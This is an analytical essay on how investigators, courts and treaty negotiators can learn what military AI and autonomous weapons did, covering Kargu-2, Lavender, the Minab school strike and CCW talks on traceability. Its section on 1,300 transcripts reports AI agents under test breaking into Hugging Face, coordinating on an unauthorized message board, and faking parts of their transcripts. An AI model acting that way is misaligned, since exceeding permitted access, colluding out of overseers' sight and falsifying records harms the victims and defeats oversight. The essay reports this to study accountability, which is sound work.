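Wreckage alone wouldn't have shown whether a Kargu-2 had been used autonomously. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge that it looks exactly the same when used manually, because the difference is in the programming. An investigator would have needed the mission settings or the records from the operator's control unit. Jack McDonald, who lectures on war at King's College London, pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting, so it is hard even to say which weapon caused which losses.

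Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported that the manufacturer, STM, responded to the panel by denying that the drone could strike autonomously. But STM had advertised the drone as using on-board machine-learning algorithms to respond to targets such as vehicles and people. Both claims can be true if the software recognises a target and leaves the decision to attack to a person. Neither establishes what happened in Libya, because neither describes how anyone used the drone there.

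The panel's job was to monitor an arms embargo, not to find out who was responsible for particular attacks. It listed Turkey as responsible for sending the Kargu-2 to Libya, a transfer it identified on 27 May 2020, two months after the offensive began. It did not hold anyone responsible for what the weapon did there. Investigators looking into a possible war crime would have wanted different records, and might not have got them.

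### Drones that finish an attack alone

Jamming in Ukraine has given both armies a reason to build drones that can finish an attack without a pilot. With terminal guidance, a pilot flies the drone by video and marks a target on the screen. Software then keeps the drone pointed at the marked shape if the link fails. Because the pilot selected the target, the drone isn't an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, unless the software can choose a different target.

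If a drone loses its link 500 metres from a tank while flying at 100 kilometres per hour, it flies alone for eighteen seconds, compared with the munition's twenty-two minutes. If the unit has kept the pilot's video, investigators can see what the pilot marked and judge whether it was a lawful target. They can't see whether the software switched from the tank to a car behind it in the last few seconds, although they may be able to tell from where the drone hit. Investigators therefore lose much less evidence when the link fails after a person has made a recorded choice.

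The makers of Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone, told New Scientist in 2023 that it had found and attacked targets without human help on a small scale. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, lists it with Gospel and the Kargu-2 as examples from reports suggesting that armies may already be using weapons with some autonomous capabilities. Gospel, an Israeli system, doesn't fit this list well because it reportedly recommends buildings for people to approve as targets. The claim about Saker Scout calls for caution, since a company that sells drones to an army under heavy jamming has a commercial reason to say that they work without a pilot.

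To establish that a Saker Scout had selected its own target, investigators would need much the same evidence as in Libya: the settings for that flight and the record of what the operator did. Videos of successful strikes are a poor substitute because the unit that launched the drone decides which attacks the public sees and where each video begins and ends.

### Lavender and the army's reply

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call described an Israeli system called Lavender, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. According to these officers, Lavender scored people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled that of known militants, and at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. The army checked a sample and found that about 90% of the marks were correct. Some officers then spent about twenty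 seconds on each person before approving an attack, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

The army replied that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definition.

If the officers' figures are right and the error rate was the same for everyone marked, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. But the count depends on whom the army considers a militant, which outsiders can't check. The officers also said that the model could mistake police and civil defence workers for militants because they communicated in similar ways. If so, some people understood one of the model's common mistakes without knowing anything about its inner workings.

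The two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to, because a database can contain scores and an army can require independent checks that some officers rush through. Much of the disagreement is about facts that computers can easily record, such as what the screen showed about a person and how long the officer looked at it before approving the strike. A court with those records could learn a great deal about the officer's conduct without knowing how the model calculated its scores.

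Lavender isn't an autonomous weapon on either account, because a person had to approve each attack and could have refused. But the approvals are in doubt, and the army, which holds the evidence about them, has denied the allegation without opening its records, so readers can only weigh what anonymous officers said against an official statement.

### The school in Minab

The strikes on Iran that began on 28 February 2026 have produced more evidence, though most of it comes from leaks. On the first day, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab while children were in class. The Intercept (2026) reported in March that at least 175 people had died. Later counts are somewhat lower. Drop Site News reported at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers (WBOI, *New report details airstrike on Iranian school*, 2026). A UN fact-finding mission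 used a local prosecutor's figures, which also showed 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran*.

The US military had used AI widely in choosing targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help select weapons. Maven combines data from many sources to help people make decisions. But its wide use in the campaign doesn't show that it picked out this building.

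According to The New York Times (2026), a preliminary US investigation found that officers at US Central Command had worked out the coordinates for the strike on the school from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information. The school had once been part of the Iranian naval base next door, which the Americans were attacking. An official told The Intercept that the strike was a "targeting error". The missile, which the Times describes as a Tomahawk, was following coordinates that people had given it, so investigators have to explain why the officers believed the building was still part of the base, rather than how the missile selected its target.

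People with knowledge of the Iran school strike disagree about how much AI contributed to it. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (Bloomberg reporting, carried by The Straits Times) says that Pentagon investigators found flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an over-reliance on AI. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Semafor says that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while the base at Minab was a known, fixed site. It also says that the school was easy to find, even in Iranian business listings.

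These accounts are compatible, because over-reliance on AI is also a human failing, but they imply different remedies. If the problem was an old database entry, the military should update its databases. If officers had stopped checking entries because software processed targets faster than they could, better data would reduce the errors but not restore the checks.

In July, sources told CNN that the platform on which the Pentagon develops targets contained repeated warnings to verify outdated intelligence again, and that officials ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). If this is true, the software was transparent in the respect that mattered most, because its users could see that they should not rely on the information in front of them. The commander in the ambulance case had only a general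 statement that her munition "may misidentify vehicles". Officials who bypass a specific warning about the age of their evidence have much less of an excuse than she did, and a prosecutor could more easily argue that they knowingly took a risk.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had already argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. This argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on how much AI contributed. An attacker who can check if a building is a school has to do so, whether the outdated information came from software or paper records.

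Outsiders have had almost no direct access to the records. President Trump first claimed, without evidence, that Iran had hit the school. The Pentagon opened a fuller investigation in March, and The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that Pentagon investigators interviewed service members who took part in the strike. The public knows about the findings only through anonymous sources. The Washington Post spoke to more than a dozen people, all on condition of anonymity, for a story that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also ran. Such sources may be honest, but an officer has a reason to blame the software, while an official who championed it has a reason to blame the officer, and the records could show which of them is right.

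By October, officials said that the report had been nearly complete for several months, but advisers to the defence secretary planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Pentagon's official position was that the investigation was still going on. A provision in the House's draft defence bill, as The Straits Times describes it, would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. The 30 days would not begin as long as the Pentagon called the investigation unfinished.

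No one has been publicly held accountable for the deaths. Scahill told WBOI that the US had announced no compensation for the families. In November, according to Báo Gia Lai, an Iranian vice-president said Iran was pursuing cases over Minab in the United States and four European countries. State immunity may be an obstacle to those cases.

The families in Minab have had to rely on what American newspapers learn from leaks, but the Pentagon has given some families of its own dead information directly. After an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on 1 March, the Army produced a report of nearly 400 pages, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. The Army hasn't published it, and the copy CBS saw was heavily redacted. But a general briefed at least three of the families in person, and one briefing lasted about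 three hours. Several relatives were still frustrated by what they saw as a lack of accountability. This wasn't an AI case, but it shows that the military can explain a good deal to bereaved families without publishing secret material.

### Reading 1,300 transcripts

Outsiders had much better access in a civilian investigation that summer. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let in two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at the company.

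OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. The investigators matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They established that about 1,200 agents had used the board, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They estimate that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of what agents did on the board.

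They did this without being able to explain how the models worked internally. An agent's written reasoning may not match the computation behind its actions, but records of which agents sent and read each message don't depend on that reasoning. If an army kept equally good records of its targeting software, outsiders could reconstruct what an officer did in twenty seconds with Lavender, or which warnings someone dismissed before Minab.

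Investigators needed people to explain even these records to them. Wijk and colleagues at first thought the word "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. The agents had also faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The transcripts were so long that other AI agents did much of the reading, and the investigators took some time to notice those agents' mistakes.

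OpenAI chose the dates and questions that the investigation covered, and it could remove non-public information from the report. It first provided only about 285 transcripts, then supplied the larger set after the investigators pointed out that their data was incomplete. Wijk and colleagues say they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Still, investigators who need another invitation are in a weaker position than a court that can demand the files. The Decoder reports that METR now wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the worst of them, or at least review the company's own investigation.

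The comparison with war is also imperfect. OpenAI's agents ran on servers that kept most of their records, whereas a munition carries its record to the target. OpenAI had no enemy who could use the transcripts to defeat its agents. But these differences explain little about Lavender and Minab, because the relevant records would be on the army's own computers and a court could examine them in private.

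### Which obstacle came first

The table compares what outsiders could learn. In the Tornado case, the outsiders are the British investigators.

| Case | What outsiders could examine or hear | What they still couldn't establish | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tornado, 2003 | Data recorder, wreckage, and statements from both countries' personnel | The exact cause of the IFF failure | Incomplete physical evidence |
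| Kargu-2, 2020 | Evidence of who supplied it, and a general account of its use | Whether any drone chose its own target, or killed anyone | No settings or control records |
| Saker Scout | The developers' claims | What happened in any particular autonomous attack | No independent record |
| Lavender | Anonymous officers and the army's reply | What officers saw and how carefully they checked | Secrecy |
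| Minab, 2026 | Leaks, witnesses in Minab, and public evidence about the school | How much AI contributed, and who ignored the warnings | Secrecy |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and company researchers | A small part of the activity | Volume, and OpenAI's control over the terms |

Secrecy was clearly the main obstacle in two of the five military cases. The missing records in Libya and Ukraine may be secret, or nobody may have kept them. A lost or missing link certainly contributed to the Tornado's destruction, but the inquiry still found out what happened. Link problems may also have mattered in Libya and Ukraine, where jamming was common. An uninterpretable model was not investigators' main obstacle in any of the five cases.

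Investigators have to get past secrecy before they face the problem of interpreting a model. The Patriot's criteria were readable, and no outsider has tested Lavender or examined the settings of a Kargu-2 that flew in Libya. If a court obtained Lavender's scores, it might find that no one could explain why a particular man had received a high one. But a good deal of the uncertainty in these cases concerns people's conduct, and investigators could reduce it without being able to interpret neural networks.

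Five cases are also too few to support percentages, and they aren't a random sample. The Tornado crew's government could ask an ally for evidence. Lavender became known because officers talked to journalists, and Minab because the dead were children in a school and American officials leaked the findings. Other attacks receive much less attention. On 1 September 2026, US strikes killed five civilians at and near a wedding in Kuhestak, a small town 31 miles south of Minab. Vice President Vance said the government would investigate, but Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5* found no sign that an investigation was under way. Nobody outside the military can tell whether software helped select that target.

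The sample probably makes secrecy look less common than it is, because uses that were kept completely secret cannot appear in it. It may also exaggerate AI's role in mistakes, because a possible link to AI draws reporters to strikes they would otherwise ignore.

Strikes by munitions that have lost their link are probably the most under-represented cases. If such a munition kills three people on a farm road, the army that launched it may never learn what it hit. The survivors will find fragments that look the same whether a person or a machine chose the target, and they may have no reason to suspect that no operator was watching.

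## What states have agreed to explain and disclose

British investigators could reconstruct the loss of the Tornado because an ally chose to help them. A treaty could make such help a duty, and from 2024 to 2026 states discussed what an agreement on autonomous weapons might contain. They met in the Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a sentence. Even reluctant military powers will therefore accept the sentences that remain, and at least one of them probably wouldn't accept those that were deleted.

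### A ban that depends on effects

The group's Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" of possible elements for an agreement. In January 2026, he presented changes to it online to observers, including campaign groups and states outside the convention (Acheson, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). The version of 18 December 2025 had two tiers, which would prohibit some uses of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) and allow the rest under conditions (GGE on LAWS, 2025, *Rolling text*).

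The first tier covered weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or that nobody can use lawfully. It also banned the use of any weapon whose "effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as the law of war requires in the circumstances. For all other autonomous weapons, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should also ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its own mission, for example by learning in flight, and that it can disable itself or be switched off in time.

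Under this ban, the munition from the ambulance case might be lawful over desert but unlawful over farmland, where nobody had measured how often it errs. But the "and" in the ban is ambiguous. The ban could prohibit any weapon unless its users can both anticipate and limit its effects, or it could prohibit only weapons whose effects they can neither anticipate nor limit. Under the second, looser reading, an army could launch a munition with an unknown error rate as long as it limited the search area. The stricter reading fits the rule of proportionality better, since that rule already requires an army to forecast civilian harm.

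The words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable" don't appear in the December text. Under the text, states should ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limits and likely effects, but the only methods it mentions are testing, guidance, instructions and training. An army could do all four without anyone examining the network.

### Four words in paragraph 39(c)

By July, predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability were in paragraph 39(c) of the draft final report. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats this clause and the ban on unforeseeable effects, by then paragraph 32, as a pair that puts the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. The pairing makes sense because a state can hardly anticipate what a weapon will do if it isn't predictable and reliable.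 Traceability and explainability help less with prediction, but they help someone check afterwards whether the prediction was reasonable.

Delegates argued about the clause at the group's last session, which began on 31 August. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) provides unofficial transcripts produced by speech-recognition software. The software garbled some words ("should" appears at one point as "shoot"), so the exact wording is uncertain, but the delegates' positions are clear enough.

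Mexico welcomed predictability, explainability and traceability as a foundation for meaningful human control and accountability. Peru wanted to keep these three terms and reliability because it considered all four key to complying with the law of war. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with these weapons, defended predictability and reliability as "ordinary common sense" that any responsible user would want. Australia found it hard to use several terms with separate technical meanings. It wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" because it thought a system needed to be only predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. Singapore agreed, noting that the United Arab Emirates and others had repeatedly asked what standard the clause set.

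The UK objected to "traceable" because other delegations might misunderstand it. Its delegate explained that the term generally means being able to reconstruct an AI system's life cycle, the data behind it and the logic of its decisions, not tracing a weapon back to an accountable person. The UK considered this so close to explainability that it suggested using only that word.

On the morning of 3 September, the chair presented a revised draft, according to the United Nations transcript. It kept "reliable", "predictable" and "traceable" but dropped "explainable". He said he had tried to clarify the terms for delegations that didn't regard them as agreed language in the law of war. He had also softened the start of the paragraph to say that states would ensure that people *can* understand a weapon, because it is difficult to ensure that they do.

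That afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, Chile, Pakistan, Austria and Peru regretted the removal of "explainable", as did Stop Killer Robots. The United States preferred to delete the whole clause, though it was willing to work on the concepts if others insisted. It also wanted the surrounding paragraphs to state that their purpose was compliance with the law of war. Israel supported deletion and objected especially to "traceable", saying it was unclear what standard the term set or how it related to the law of war.

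Turkey objected more narrowly that nobody can guarantee absolute predictability for a learning system or any other complex system, including a human operator. It asked only for a qualifier such as "reasonably" or "sufficiently". Pakistan replied that it wasn't asking for absolute predictability and would accept a qualifier, which seems to answer Turkey's objection.

Israel's objection is harder to answer, because whether a commander may lawfully launch a weapon depends on what she can expect at the time, and a good record of the flight doesn't change that. But Pakistan said it couldn't see how states would ensure accountability without traceability, and the Kargu-2 case supports its view. Nobody could show whether that drone had chosen its own targets in Libya, because the UN panel had no settings or control records.

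A representative of Nottingham University proposed definitions of all four terms. Traceability would mean recording, keeping and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour, which is clear enough for an engineer to implement. Explainability would mean "understanding inputs, outputs, behavior, and performance" under foreseeable conditions. This definition is too weak, because a firm could meet it with a table of test results without explaining any of them.

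### What the group adopted

The group adopted its report early on 5 September, after the chair proposed stopping the clock so that it would officially still be Friday. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version contains none of the four terms. It says that Russia, the United States and other states weakened the text, removed references to design, development and ethical considerations, and replaced references to international law in general with references to the law of war alone.

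Explainability was already missing from the draft of 3 September. The other three terms were still there that afternoon, so they must have been removed in the last day and a half. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) noted that the agreed text wasn't public when the Dutch foreign minister announced it. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, now lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

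The chair's own summary is consistent with what Human Rights Watch reports. A week later, he presented the report to a preparatory meeting, whose transcript the UN published as *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said that the measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects, and he used none of the four terms. He may have left them out only because the speech was short, but Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. On the narrowing of the law, the chair used a slightly broader phrase than Human Rights Watch did, "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could include some human rights law. This could matter to families of people killed, because human rights law has its own duty to investigate killings.

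Dropping "design" and "development" from the text may matter as much as dropping the four terms. In December, states had provisionally agreed that they must take the prohibitions and measures into account when designing and developing a weapon. In the ambulance case, the firm and the procurement officials made most of their mistakes at those stages. A text that concentrates on use directs attention to the commander, who knew less than the firm and the officials did. The text still includes legal reviews, which at least take place before anyone launches the weapon.

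It is less clear what happened to the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit. Human Rights Watch mentions restrictions on systems that can't comply with the law, and the chair mentioned prohibitions, but neither account refers to this ban. On 3 September the United States repeated its technical concerns about the ban and said it overlapped with other paragraphs. By the next evening, the paragraph on legal reviews had moved from number 38 to 37, so the group had deleted or merged at least one earlier paragraph. The existing law on indiscriminate attacks applies either way, but it isn't safe to assume that every state accepted the December sentence.

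States also disagreed over whether to use the word "prohibited". Russia wanted to write that such weapons "must not be used", and called the change stylistic. Norway agreed that the two meant more or less the same thing, but thought "prohibited" expressed the two tiers more clearly. Cuba said it could not accept any weakening of the prohibition. Russia's wording seems to have been adopted, since Turkey listed paragraphs 31 and 32 the next evening among those that used "must".

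Shortly before the group adopted the report, Turkey said that the text created no new legal obligations and that nobody should read it as "requiring the sharing of proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets", according to a United Nations transcript. No other delegation responded before the meeting ended. Turkey's interpretation doesn't bind other states, but it is close to what they had all been discussing. Even the December draft only encouraged states to exchange information voluntarily about how they review weapons, "bearing in mind national security considerations or commercial restrictions on proprietary information", and did not require them to share the material Turkey listed.

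### Why effects counted for more than code

Article 36's proposal would prohibit some weapons because nobody can explain how they work, whatever their test results. In the states' texts from December to September, however, explainability appeared only among the measures that states "should" take. Under the prohibitions in those texts, a weapon could be unlawful if its users couldn't foresee or limit what it would do.

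This is partly because the law of war already judges attacks by their expected effects, so states could present the ban as a restatement of existing duties. They had no such starting point for explainability, which the UK said had no distinct legal meaning. A test based on effects also applies to any technology, and a contractor can't satisfy it by attaching a heat map that misrepresents how a bad network works. Readability is neither required nor enough to pass such a test, so an unreadable network could pass if its effects were well measured.

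The weakness is that the state using the weapon also judges whether it could foresee the effects. After 300 trials over desert without a wrong attack, an army could honestly say it expected at most about one wrong attack in a hundred there. If it said the same about farmland, another government could challenge the claim only if it could see where the trials were held. Explainability and traceability would have made such claims easier to check. Without them, states may have accepted that they must foresee a weapon's effects, but they haven't agreed to show anyone how they did so.

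The ICRC, whose views carry weight because of its special role in the law of war, wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. In August it also asked states to restore a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It is concerned that a weapon could be instructed to attack a bus carrying soldiers, then strike it the next day when only civilians are aboard. The rule would do much to protect those passengers, but it would not protect the medics in the ambulance, because the munition that hit them was searching for a rocket launcher, which is military by nature.

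The adopted definition also raises a problem of disclosure. On the last evening, the chair put on record that a system belongs in the category because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended. It doesn't belong there if people have themselves chosen a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. The capability test is a good answer to a manufacturer who says its drone is meant for manual use. But unless the owner shows someone the software or demonstrates the weapon, other states have to rely on advertisements and wreckage, which established little about the Kargu-2.

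### Whom the text would inform

The December draft is the group's fullest account of who should know what. The table lists each audience and how firmly the draft committed states to informing it.

| Audience | What they would get | How firm the commitment was |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operators | Understandable controls, instructions and training | States "should" provide them |
| The chain of command | Knowledge of the weapon's capabilities, limits and likely effects | States "should" ensure it |
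| The state's own lawyers | A review of each new weapon and of any significant change to its targeting | States "should" conduct it, in addition to their legal obligations |
| The state's own investigators | An internal system for investigating and reporting incidents | States "must" ensure it |
| Other states | Whatever a state volunteers about its reviews | Encouraged, with exceptions for security and trade secrets |
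| Legislatures, foreign courts and victims | No specific right to information | None |

States' commitments to explain and disclose put people who work for the state first and people it might have harmed last. When the group discussed the measures for lawyers and commanders in March, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) proposed deleting the words "in addition to their legal obligations" because the campaign wanted the whole text to become binding law.

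The clause on investigations was the most promising for outsiders, because states "must" comply with it. In September Peru was willing to drop the word "internal", which would have left room for investigators from outside the state. Ukraine said that the duty to investigate doesn't fall exclusively under a state's internal jurisdiction. But the chair then shortened the clause to what he considered essential, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". A state could comply with such a clause by running an honest inquiry and keeping all of it secret.

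### Two more years of drafting

By September, 76 states supported negotiating a binding treaty, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were members of the convention, a majority of its membership. In a committee of the UN General Assembly in October, 163 states called for negotiations. At the convention's Review Conference in November, seven members (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations.

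AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that the conference decided to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. The expert group will draft the instrument and recommend its legal form, and Anews notes that a binding protocol is still an option. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement finished by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and repeated its call to ban unpredictable weapons.

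Supporters of traceability can propose it again, and several accepted the September text because they expected to do so. Ireland wanted to keep some form of the three concepts that were still in the clause on 3 September, so that its future delegates could pursue them. Supporters will now have to restore the terms over the objections of states that have already refused them. Under a consensus rule, a duty to hand over source code seems unachievable, and even a duty to keep flight records will be difficult to secure.

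The majority could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. It could require members to record and explain attacks, and might gradually change what other governments consider normal. But Russia and the United States never joined the mine treaty and would be unlikely to join this one, even though outsiders most need to see the records of states like these.

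### What two governments require of themselves

The United States preferred to remove "traceable" from the Geneva text, but its own rules use the word. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, and its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires systems with AI to comply with them. The "traceable" principle requires that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and that its methods, data sources and documentation be transparent and auditable. The "governable" principle requires, among other things, that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

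If the state in the ambulance case had followed the first principle, its officials would have insisted on seeing the training images. The second principle would have helped less, because nobody could deactivate the munition once the link was down. The directive also requires a weapon to finish its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else to stop or request further instructions. The munition met this requirement because it stayed inside its rectangle and hit the ambulance within forty minutes.

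Senior Pentagon officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive this for urgent military need. These rules may have changed, because the presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive that contains them.

The United States can accept traceability at home and resist the word abroad without being hypocritical. The Pentagon decides what counts as an "appropriate understanding" and can revise its own principle, whereas other governments could use the same word in an international text to criticise American practice. But the Pentagon has for six years told its own engineers to use traceability, which weakens any suggestion that it is too vague to use.

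Britain's rules are similar. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, its 2022 policy on military AI, the Ministry of Defence says that relevant individuals must appropriately understand AI-enabled systems and their outputs, and that designers must build in ways to make this possible. It also says that absolute transparency about how each system works is neither desirable nor practicable. The British delegate in Geneva similarly asked for systems to be explainable to those who make decisions about developing and using them. Under both countries' rules, the people who must understand a weapon are mainly those who work on or with it. That would help the commander and the officials, but it gives the medics' families no right to an explanation.

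### What legislatures and courts can see

National legislatures can require more disclosure than a consensus text. The US Congress has required the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing its directive on autonomous weapons, and to report regularly until the end of 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. These requirements partly open what Ashley Deeks calls the double black box, because members of Congress who know a weapon exists can at least ask how its makers tested it.

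But a list of approved weapons contains nothing about a particular strike. To learn about one, members depend on the military to recognise an incident, investigate it and finish the report. The Minab case shows how easily this process can stall, because the proposed 30-day deadline for giving Congress the findings starts only when the Pentagon says the investigation is complete. Congress could instead count the 30 days from the strike and require an interim report with the software version, the system's recommendations and the warnings people saw, which the committee could read in private.

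Legislatures in countries that import their weapons are in a weaker position. Marijan, in a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, warned that armed forces tend to think of transparency as something for their own operators. In an importing army, even the operators may not have it. If the foreign firm withholds the training data and the foreign government classifies the trial reports, a defence minister can answer every question from parliament truthfully and still tell it nothing useful. The importing government has most influence before it signs the contract, when it can refuse to buy the weapon unless it gets the trial reports.

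Courts usually get involved last, and only if someone brings a case. American courts can examine secret evidence in private, but the government can claim that disclosure would endanger national security, and judges often accept this. A judge also can't order anyone to produce a flight log that was never recorded. A traceability requirement would therefore have helped courts, even without giving outsiders a new right of access, because it would have ensured that records were kept.

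### When the supplier objects

Suppliers sometimes know more about a system's limits than the soldiers who use it, so they might help oversee its use. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons might eventually be important for national defence, but current models weren't reliable enough to run them. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged this in court. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

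Amodei objected to autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability and didn't argue that their decisions must be explainable. His objection was close to that of the states that wanted to ban weapons with unforeseeable effects. He had better evidence than most of those states, because a developer sees its model fail in thousands of tests that diplomats don't hear about.

The Pentagon argued that the law and elected officials, not a company, should decide how the military uses a tool. This is a strong argument in a democracy. Anthropic answers to its owners and customers, and another firm's executives might use the same power to block an operation that the public supports. But the argument depends on elected officials having enough information to decide, which Congress often lacks. A supplier's veto is also weak, because the military can buy from a competitor. On a classified network, the supplier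 may be unable to check whether the military is following its conditions.

Suppliers could disclose what they know about a system's errors, which would be less contentious and probably more useful. A government could require each firm to send its full test results, including the conditions of every trial, to the military's reviewers and to a legislative committee with security clearance. The firm would have no say over whether the army launched the weapon. In the ambulance case, the firm would only have had to report that all 300 trials took place in desert and state this in the commander's manual.
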